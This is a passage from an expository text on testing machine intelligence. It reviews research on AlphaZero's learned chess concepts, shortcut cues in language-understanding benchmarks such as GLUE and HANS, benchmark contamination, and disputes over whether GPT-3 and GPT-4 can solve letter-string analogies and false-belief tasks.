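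The researchers had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but this didn't happen. Participants who had just read about machines with impressive abilities considered logic no less central to human nature than the other participants did. The study therefore supports the bias explanation less strongly than its name suggests. In the AI effect that McCorduck and Tesler described, an accomplishment loses its standing once a machine has it, whereas here the accomplishments kept their standing and other attributes gained. The participants were also rating what is essential to being human, which isn't the same as what counts as intelligence. The experiments do show that hearing about AI can shift people's criteria toward whatever machines still lack, even when nobody has given them a reason to think those things matter more. Santoro and Monin collected these data before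 ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether regular users would still react this way.

### What AlphaZero's network contains

Later chess programs allow a more direct test of the "only brute force" claim, because researchers can look inside them. AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the probability of each possible move and the expected result of the game. A search procedure uses these estimates to choose which lines to explore. During training, the network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games, so each round of search improves the network's estimates.

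McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, switched off the search and looked for human chess concepts in the network. They defined each concept as a function of the position. For example, "has the bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. For each concept they fitted a probe, a simple formula for predicting the concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. They fitted most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and scored them on 30,000 others.

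A probe could succeed just because the concept is easy to read off the board. To guard against this, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw input and to an untrained network. These probes generally did badly. During training, many concepts were hard to predict from the network for roughly the first 32,000 of a million steps, then quickly became much easier. This information was usually available by the tenth of the network's twenty layers.

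The researchers also compared one probe's output with the overall score from Stockfish, a conventional engine, and examined the positions where the two disagreed most. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe favored White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. It looks as if the network had already accounted for the capture while Stockfish's formula still counted the queen.

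McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations. A successful probe shows that information about king safety, for example, is present in the network in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. The match with human ideas is also imperfect. As AlphaZero became stronger, its assessment of threats first came closer to Stockfish's and then moved away. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a chess machine has only speed. AlphaZero's network developed something close to many human concepts without anyone programming them in, whereas people built such concepts into Deep Blue's evaluation function.

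### Lessons for four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and searched for a direction in the network's internal values that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. They kept a candidate concept only if another AI system improved at relevant positions after seeing examples of it, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

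In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero, playing White, instead retreats the queen to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes the pressure off the black king, but it's the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind, studied examples showing AlphaZero's moves, and then took another test. Schut and colleagues, who call the study preliminary, report that all four improved. With so few players, some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles, and the researchers measured success by agreement with AlphaZero. But the result bears directly on the old complaint, because nobody can teach a grandmaster to examine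 millions of positions a second, so whatever the four players learned from the examples must work at human speed.

### Strong play without search

AlphaZero and Deep Blue both search when they play. Ruoss and colleagues instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to imitate the judgments of a strong engine that does search. The transformer then chose moves from its own estimates, without searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which reports independent work on similar networks, credits this approach with reaching grandmaster strength.

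So a machine can play like a grandmaster without searching during the game. A sceptic can fairly reply that the brute force just happened earlier, since an engine did an enormous amount of searching to produce the training data. But the network can't simply be memorising the results of those searches, because games soon reach positions that are in no database, and it has to get those right too.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* also has an example that resembles the test for a shortcut. Its network, CF-240M, finds a pawn move that traps a white rook when a white pawn directly behind the rook blocks its retreat. When the researchers removed that white pawn, the network no longer chose the move. It was evidently responding to the feature that makes the trap work, although a few positions picked by the network's developers are only illustrations.

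### No talk of poetry

If brute force were the reason Deep Blue lacked all the other traits Hofstadter expected, machines that rely on it less should have more of those traits, and they do have some. AlphaZero learns, which Davis listed among the things Deep Blue couldn't do, and its network contains something like the concepts he found missing.

But these gains are limited to chess. McGrath and colleagues can read from AlphaZero's network whether a king is in check, but the network can't answer Davis's question about checkmate, because it outputs only move probabilities and an expected result. Schut and colleagues had to extract the new concepts, choose the examples and arrange the lessons themselves, and still found it hard to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying.

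## Reading benchmarks: when the charge was right

Deep Blue could at least play chess. The language systems of the late 2010s scored close to people, and sometimes above them, on reading tests, but critics suspected that they couldn't do even what the tests were supposed to measure. For several well-known tests, experiments showed that the critics were largely right.

Many of these tests used natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a large collection of such items. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and the entailed hypothesis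 is "There are at least three people on a loading dock". To see that this follows, a reader has to know that women and men are people, add one and two, and work out that all three are on the dock. The neutral hypothesis is that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she isn't taking money for them.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Four of the tasks are forms of NLI. Others ask whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The overall score is the plain average of the nine task scores. Developers usually took a model already trained on a large amount of general text and fine-tuned it, which means training it further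 on examples of each task.

To find out how well people do, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers, who do small jobs online for pay. For each task, the workers practised on 20 examples and could check the answers, and those who got fewer than 65% right were turned away. For nearly every task, the researchers then drew 500 test items at random, collected five workers' answers to each, and used the majority answer. The result was 87.1, against 83.9 for the best model in May 2019. (The title refers to BERT, Google's influential language model of 2018, and a variant called BigBird.)

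Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative because the workers had so little training. On the Quora task, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures, but it had trained on 364,000 examples. When the researchers cut that to 1,000, BERT did worse than the workers.

By early July 2019 a model had passed the human baseline with a score of 88.4, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, had already prepared a replacement with eight harder tasks. In one of them, a system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. They estimated human performance at 89.8, nearly 20 points above their best BERT-based system. By early January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena had both passed that human estimate, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from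 Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

DeBERTa scored 90.3. AI Index (2021), an annual report on progress in AI, pointed out that the model had passed people in average score but not on every task. *DeBERTa* (2020), the developers' own paper, calls the result a milestone but says the model is "by no means" at a human level of language understanding.

A half-point lead is also very small when the baseline is this rough. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that people and systems had mostly answered different sets of items. On BoolQ, a task with yes/no questions about a passage, systems answered the full test set, while people answered only 100 items, about 3% of it, and scored 89%. The usual 95% confidence interval for that human score runs from about 81% to 94%, a range that includes the BoolQ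 scores of all five leading systems in 2023.

Wrong answer keys lower people's scores more than systems' scores. In one BoolQ item, the passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it's bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. Someone who reads the passage properly will lose the point, while a system that has picked up statistical patterns from the training examples may get it, because it can reach the official answer without evidence from the passage.

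### Answers from half an item

Gururangan and colleagues looked for such patterns in NLI by training a basic text classifier, which uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to label hypotheses without the premise. Nobody can say whether "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from a sentence they haven't read, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. It was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection that GLUE includes, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

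The clues came from the crowdworkers who wrote the items. They saw a premise and had to invent one hypothesis of each type, and they found quick ways to do it. For a contradiction, they often added a negative word such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Mentions of cats also indicated contradiction, probably because many of the original photographs showed dogs. For a neutral hypothesis, the workers added a purpose or a reason, which made the sentence longer. For an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, so that a dog on a beach became an animal outdoors. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors".

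This experiment shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the leading systems used it. To test that, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it hadn't. The best of three NLI systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on the clues. That is probably right, but some items may be easy for other reasons. A system that used only those clues would also score far below 72.7% on the hard items, because those are the ones where the clues led the classifier to the wrong answer.

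GLUE had anticipated the problem by including, alongside its nine tasks, a diagnostic set of NLI items written by hand. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did no better than chance on it. In mid-2019, when the best GLUE average was already above the human one, the best model scored 0.42 on this set, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.80. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Wang and colleagues had designed the items to be difficult and the people were six researchers in the field rather than crowdworkers. Still, the gap is wide, and the GLUE average did not show it.

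### Breaking the link between cue and answer

To find out whether a system is using a cue, researchers have to separate the cue from the right answer, as Oscar Pfungst did when he tested Clever Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers. Two studies in 2019 did the equivalent for language models.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined a test in which the system must choose the missing step of an argument. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The system must choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which supports the claim, and "All other search engines redirect to Google", which undermines it. Over 20 training runs, BERT's median score was 71% and its best was 77%, three points below the average for untrained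 people. This was surprising because BERT had only 1,210 training examples and the arguments depend on knowledge that the items don't provide.

Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a clue to the correct answer. It appeared in only one of the two options in 64% of items, and in those items the option with "not" was correct 61% of the time. Words like "is" and "do" were weaker clues. When BERT was given only the two options, without the claim or reason, its best run still reached 71% accuracy.

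They then added a reversed copy of every item. In the reversed Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, so the correct option is now the one about all other search engines redirecting to Google. Each option is therefore right once and wrong once, and no rule based only on the options can score above 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, reached at most 53% on the new test, with a median of 50%. Niven and Kao give human scores only for the original items, but anyone who can follow the argument should also be able to answer when the claim is negated.

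McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from guesses about which rules a system might have learned. They suspected three, and built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from sentences where each rule gives the wrong answer:

| Suspected rule | Premise | What the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: anything made from the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
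| Subsequence: any unbroken run of words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: any complete grammatical part follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In the first example, "the", "doctor", "paid" and "actor" all occur in the premise, so the overlap rule predicts entailment. It ignores "was" and "by", which show that the actor paid the doctor. But the rule works well in the MultiNLI training data. Among the items where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it, so a system that always followed it would be right on 89% of those items.

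HANS has 30,000 items, and each rule gives the right answer on half of the items that test it. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three other systems, all of which had trained on MultiNLI and scored well on its own test. All four were nearly always correct when the rule gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one. A system confused by the sentences would have guessed and scored around 50%, so scores this far below chance are good evidence that the systems were following something close to the suspected rules. BERT got 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

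Crowdworkers found HANS hard too, averaging 76%, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the rule gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so their mistakes had a different cause.

### Was the ability missing?

Other research had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT therefore had the information it needed to work out who paid whom, but that training on MultiNLI had done little to make it use that information. So they retrained the systems on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new items constructed like those in HANS, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT and most of the others then did very well on HANS.

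The systems might only have memorised the sentence patterns, so the researchers also left some patterns out of the training data and tested BERT on those. BERT handled new patterns that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow, perhaps because the hypothesis never followed from the passives in its training data, and it had learned a new shortcut from them. The extra training also helped on another group's test, which used comparisons and a different vocabulary. The improvement was large for short sentences and modest for long ones.

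A sceptic could say that the extra items taught BERT a new skill instead of revealing one it already had, and these experiments can't fully rule that out. Either way, the failure was that of a particular model trained on particular data. Niven and Kao ended their paper by saying that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is a fair verdict on what BERT had learned from 1,210 flawed examples, but not on everything BERT could do, let alone on language models in general. A shortcut on one test makes the score poor evidence of the ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is absent.

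### Larger models and harder items

Scale helped more on some sentence patterns than on others. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) found that the larger version of BERT improved on the smaller one by 42.4% on sentences with relative clauses that modify nouns, but every model scored below 10% on some of the subsequence patterns.

Other researchers tried to write items without usable cues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote items in three rounds to defeat existing models. Models that saw only the hypothesis did badly, as intended, but so did RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, when it saw the whole item. In the second and third rounds it scored about 43%, only a point or so above a version that saw only the hypothesis. Such low scores also need careful interpretation. Declerck and colleagues warn that people who write against a particular model may concentrate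 on a few of its weaknesses and so overrepresent rare cases.

Even items that experts had designed to be free of cues turned out to contain some. In one Winograd Schema Challenge item, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" removed or, in the other version, repaired. The system has to say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. In May 2019, no system on the GLUE leaderboard could beat always giving the most common answer on GLUE's version of this task. Within months, the best score was 90.4%. But *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, by Ananya, explains that people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can pick the likelier pairing without picturing the scene. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the items, which people wouldn't be expected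 to be able to answer. It was still right at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the normal items, it scored above 80% in some cases. Associations between words explain part of that score, but it isn't clear that they explain all of it.

By 2024 researchers were running similar checks on larger models. Erik Arakelyan and colleagues took NLI items that six models had answered correctly and reworded the hypotheses without changing their meaning, so that "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face". On items from datasets they hadn't trained on, the models changed up to 58% of their answers. Some changes are to be expected, because a set of correct answers includes lucky guesses that a model may not repeat. But luck is unlikely to explain the highest figure, and a reader who understood both sentences would have no reason to change the answer.

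Having a model write the items doesn't remove the cues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a simple word-counting classifier, trained on SNLI hypotheses alone, correctly labelled 64% of SNLI's test items and 82% of a set GPT-4 wrote. The crowdworkers' cues seem to appear more consistently in GPT-4's items than in their own.

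Researchers are still studying SNLI's original cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. It also reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the best signs of a contradiction. The method raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2%, but SNLI's test items contain the same cues as its training items, so they are a poor test of whether ignoring the cues helps.

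### Leaked tests

As models began to train on text from across the web, which includes many benchmarks, contamination became the greater worry. GLUE kept some of its test answers private, which makes them harder to memorise but doesn't stop a system from relying on cues such as the word "nobody". Outsiders often couldn't check later models for either problem. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of two benchmarks had been in GPT-4's training data, but companies don't disclose most of what they train on.

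One response is to generate new questions for each test. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the fixed, public physics questions correctly but only 26% of the newly generated ones. Fodor takes the gap as a sign of how extensive contamination is, but that follows only if the two sets were equally difficult.

Fodor also points out that a test can lose its value without any leak. Coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how they do on other tasks. Developers who choose a model's design and training data to raise a benchmark score are coaching it far more thoroughly than any tutor could. So a benchmark may measure an ability reasonably well when it first appears and much less well two years later, even if its items haven't changed.

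### What's in a name

Benchmark names can also mislead. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, titled after a 2024 *Nature* headline, Melanie Mitchell warns that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at that ability. One of the labels in *Nature*'s graph was "General language understanding", but GLUE could be described more literally as nine tasks about English sentences, most of them multiple choice. Elazar makes a similar point about Winograd schemas, which researchers present as tests of common sense but which only require a system to work out what a pronoun refers to.

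This is the problem of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues reviewed. Fodor goes further and concludes that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to a language model's general abilities. He makes a good case against taking the scores at face value, but much of his evidence consists of scores on altered or newly written items, so it supports improving the tests more than abandoning them. Mitchell asks for tests that control for shortcuts and vary both the wording of the items and the concepts behind them.

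## Analogies and false beliefs: psychology tests given to language models

Altered test items showed that some reading systems had learned to follow cues. Researchers later altered psychology tests in a similar way to check whether language models can really draw analogies or work out what someone else believes. These experiments led to a longer argument, because a model that does worse on an altered item may lack the ability, or the alteration may have added an unrelated difficulty.

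### Letter strings

Suppose the string a b c d changes to a b c e. Asked to change i j k l in the same way, most people answer i j k m. Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this as a miniature setting for studying analogy. The solver has to notice what changed in one string and make the corresponding change in another.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. In harder items, the second string also differed in form from the first. It might run backwards (l k j i), double every letter (i i j j k k l l) or consist of words. For example, if a b c became a b d, then "cold cool warm" had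 to become "cold cool hot".

GPT-3 beat the students' average, mainly because it did better on the simplest items, and it tended to do worse on the same kinds of item as they did. Solvers had to produce the answer themselves, so lucky guesses could hardly have helped. GPT-3 also did well on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the digit-matrix result with a different model. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had become able to solve a broad range of analogy problems without direct training on them.

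### Scrambled alphabets

A model's training data contains the ordinary alphabet countless times, and probably puzzles of this kind too. Damian Hodel and Jevin West therefore used an invented alphabet in *Response* (2023). GPT-3 solved few of the puzzles, while people still did well.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each item. If b and u have swapped places, for example, q r s t should become q r s b, since b now comes after t. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer q r s u.

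On the simplest items, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Across all alphabets, people solved 75.4% of these items, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. The mix of items differed slightly between people and models, but if anything it favoured the models, since symbol items made up 14% of the people's answers and only 2% of the models'.

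Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets. GPT-4 named the next letter or symbol correctly every time, and the previous one at least 97% of the time. The researchers also gave the models instructions much like those people received, including a solved example, but the models did better with a shorter prompt. So the gap doesn't seem to come from a lack of instructions.

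### Did counting get in the way?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a solver has to convert the letters of a scrambled alphabet into positions in a list, and that this requires precise counting, which language models do badly. To test this explanation, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs.

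The first ten letters of their alphabet were x y l k w b f z t n, and the next eight were j r q a h v g m. In one item, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a few lines of code to look up the letters' positions. Counting from zero, v is at 15 and m is at 17, so the last letter moves forward two places. The last letter of the other string, f, is at 6, and the letter at 8 is t, so the answer is k w b t. Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code, or told it that positions mattered.

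GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the items without code. With code, it solved about as many as people did. When the researchers told the code-running version not to run code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped less. The researchers also tested the supposed weakness separately by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters of the scrambled alphabet were. GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart.

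In the preprint of this reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 items, including 19 of the 20 that required the next letter, but none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. Many of its errors followed a different rule that also fits the example. In one item, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which gives j r q a h, but the solver could also swap the second and fourth letters, which gives h a q r j. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people.

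Once GPT-4 had a reliable way to look up positions, it could find the rule in many strings that it is very unlikely to have seen before, so its score of 21.7% was a poor measure of whether it could recognise the analogy. It probably had not memorised the answers, because it did nearly as well with a second alphabet that the researchers had just made up.

It remains unclear why GPT-4 failed without code. Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. In the same shuffled alphabet, suppose b f z t becomes b f z n and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. Someone who sees that n comes straight after t only needs to find the letter straight after c, which is s. GPT-4 had no trouble naming the next letter in Lewis and Mitchell's own check. However, the solver must first notice how t and n are related, which is closer to the question about distances that GPT-4 nearly always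 got wrong. Millière and Rathkopf take a middle position, arguing that people also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, but that this may not hold them back, especially if they can look at the alphabet again.

A sceptic could add that code turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one. Once the letters are replaced with numbers, changing b f z t to b f z n is just changing 5 6 7 8 to 5 6 7 9. Webb and colleagues accept this but point out that people also solve new problems by turning them into ones they know, and that GPT-4 made the conversion without help. This is a good reply to the charge that GPT-4 was retrieving stored answers, but it is less persuasive on whether a model can handle an unfamiliar letter order directly, as people apparently do.

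Counting also can't explain the results on digit matrices. In the original test, the missing cell was always in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in random positions, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 still solved 79.2% when the digits were replaced with symbols, so its success depended on the familiar layout rather than on familiar digits.

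Later models did better on at least one analogy test. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 3 matched people on puzzles involving word meanings, while GPT-4 did not.

### False beliefs

The argument over letter strings closely resembles one in research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people. The standard test of this ability is the false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children have to say where Sally will look for it. A child who says "in the box" knows where the ball is but hasn't taken Sally's point of view. Children generally begin to get such questions right at around age four.

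*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two requirements for a valid test of theory of mind. The mental state must differ from the solver's own, and the solver should not be able to succeed by an easier process. False-belief tasks meet the first requirement. Whether they meet the second depends on the solver, because a model trained on hundreds of Sally-and-Anne stories might just reproduce the usual ending.

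Michal Kosinski tried to rule this out by having a research assistant, who didn't know his hypothesis, write forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). But new stories can still follow familiar plots, so Tomer Ullman changed the plots. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so anyone could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but still attributed the false belief to the person in the altered one.

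GPT-4 was less consistent than Kosinski's result suggests. Fodor cites a study in which it scored nearly 100% on some forms of the false-belief task and zero on two of five variants. Like BERT's zero on sentences that swapped subject and object, these zeros point to a wrong rule rather than confusion. GPT-4 was probably giving the answer that fits the story's usual plot.

### Knowing and committing

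James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave language models and people a wide range of theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony, but it did badly on faux pas stories, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. For example, a guest might tell her host that the curtains are horrible when the host has just bought them. Asked whether the guest knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story.

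That is literally true, so the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly, so it had apparently drawn the right inference earlier but had not stated it. With only two possible answers, the new question was also easier to guess, so the researchers needed versions of the stories that implied the speaker did know. Meta's Llama 2 had beaten people on the original question, but these versions suggested that it had done so because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story implied.

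The same follow-up raised the estimate of one model's ability and lowered the estimate of another's. It only partly excuses GPT-4. People usually draw such conclusions without prompting, and an assistant that waits for certainty before recognising an innocent mistake would be tiresome to talk to. But the faux pas test is supposed to measure what GPT-4 understands, and this is a fault in how it behaves.

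### Auxiliary oversight

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure on a test always means it lacks the ability tested. They identify three kinds of obstacle that researchers overlook.

A task demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Asking models to judge the sentences in Hu and Frank's grammar test meets both conditions, because it often lowered their scores and judging grammar is a different task from tracking it. GPT-4's reluctance to commit is similar.

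Task demands distort a comparison most when only one side faces them. In Lakretz's study of nested clauses, for example, only the people had practised. When Lampinen gave the models examples to make the comparison fairer, the models did well even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to research on animals, where psychologists try to make comparisons "species-fair".

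Limits on computation can also hide an ability. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. In one test question, someone making small lamps out of glow sticks and jars needs larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to fill in what was too big. After a few rounds of refinement it answers "jars", which makes no sense, but after more rounds it answers "glow sticks". The model and the question are the same, so the first answer was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

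Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another, much as a bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because a word from the other language gets in the way. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this in a small network trained to add numbers on a clock face. It had already learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still lowered its performance on new sums until further training removed them.

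Interference may also explain some of the trouble with scrambled alphabets. Mitchell's post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* mentions a finding that GPT-4 makes more errors when the right answer is unlikely text. A string like k w b t is presumably much rarer than i j k m. If the familiar alphabet is interfering, many of the wrong answers should follow it, as q r s u does when b and u have swapped places.

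### Real people and ideal ones

The human side of a comparison needs the same scrutiny. Millière and Rathkopf explain Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" as a combination of two mistakes, holding an inflated view of people and defining a psychological ability by the human version of it. Together these mistakes can set a standard that no machine could meet and that many people wouldn't meet.

Lewis and Mitchell's results for harder letter strings show how easily this can happen. The table gives accuracy across the different alphabets, according to how many ways the second string differs in form from the first:

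| Differences in form | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 19.5% |

People are ahead of the models in every row, but they get most items wrong in every row after the first, so only the first row supports the claim that people apply abstract rules flexibly and models don't. People's scores also fell sharply on symbol alphabets once there was one difference in form.

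Lewis and Mitchell's tests of analogies between stories had similar results. The researchers said that rewording the correct answer shouldn't affect a solver with robust analogy-making abilities. Rewording lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, so neither was robust by that standard. With only 18 stories, it is hard to say how much worse GPT-4 was. GPT-4 did differ from people when the researchers changed the order of the answers. It got all 18 right when the correct answer came first and 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way.

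Even the original claim that GPT-3 beat people depended on which people were tested. The participants Lewis and Mitchell recruited online did better on the simplest items than the Los Angeles students had.

### What makes an excuse testable

Fodor takes failures on altered items as strong evidence that language models lack robust competence. A defender of the models who blames the test for every failure will never have to admit that Fodor is right. Firestone's remedy was to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. The disputes over letter strings and faux pas show what else a fair retest requires.

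An excuse for a system's failure is more credible if there is separate evidence of the obstacle, such as GPT-4 being unable to work out how far apart two letters were. We should also be able to use it to predict which items the system will still fail. In ten of Webb and colleagues' items, the solver had to extend a string by a letter two places further on. GPT-4 could run code, but it got nine of these items wrong, all without using code to measure the gap. It did measure the gap with code on the tenth, which it got right. The sample is small, but we should expect this pattern if counting was the problem.

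The aid must also leave the tested work to the model. A program that looks up positions does this, because GPT-4 still has to decide what to compare. If the program found the rule itself, the test would reveal nothing about GPT-4's ability to draw analogies. People should get an equivalent aid if it might help them too. An excuse that works for one test also doesn't carry over to others. GPT-4's results on the rearranged digit matrices count against it until someone finds an obstacle other than counting and shows that removing it helps.

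### Infants, animals and newer models

Mitchell argues in her post that AI researchers should borrow their methods from people who study babies and animals. Babies and animals can't explain what they are thinking, and adults easily read too much or too little into their behavior. Jean Piaget, for example, concluded that infants under about nine months don't understand that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. Many later psychologists disagreed, because the infants might forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it. Memory and coordination are auxiliary demands of the task, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

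She recommends designing experiments to test rival explanations, varying the items, studying errors as closely as successes, and publishing negative results. She also wants researchers to repeat and extend each other's experiments, which she says AI conferences often look down on as "incremental". The letter-string dispute shows the value of this. Each side ran new experiments in response to the other, and we now know much more about what GPT-4 could and couldn't do than we learned from either side's first paper.

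Such exchanges are slow, though, and models change quickly. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason at length before answering, which have since become standard. De Haan and colleagues tested several of these, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, on established theory-of-mind tests. They also wrote new tasks based on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had seen the originals in training. The reasoning models did consistently better on reworded and altered tasks. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a fundamentally new kind of reasoning about minds. If so, some earlier failures were due to limits on computation.

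Other recent results are less encouraging. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) concluded that the models it tested still struggle to transfer analogies as robustly as people do. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, both could usually replace the last letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet was harder. One model, from Google's Gemma family, got the new letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

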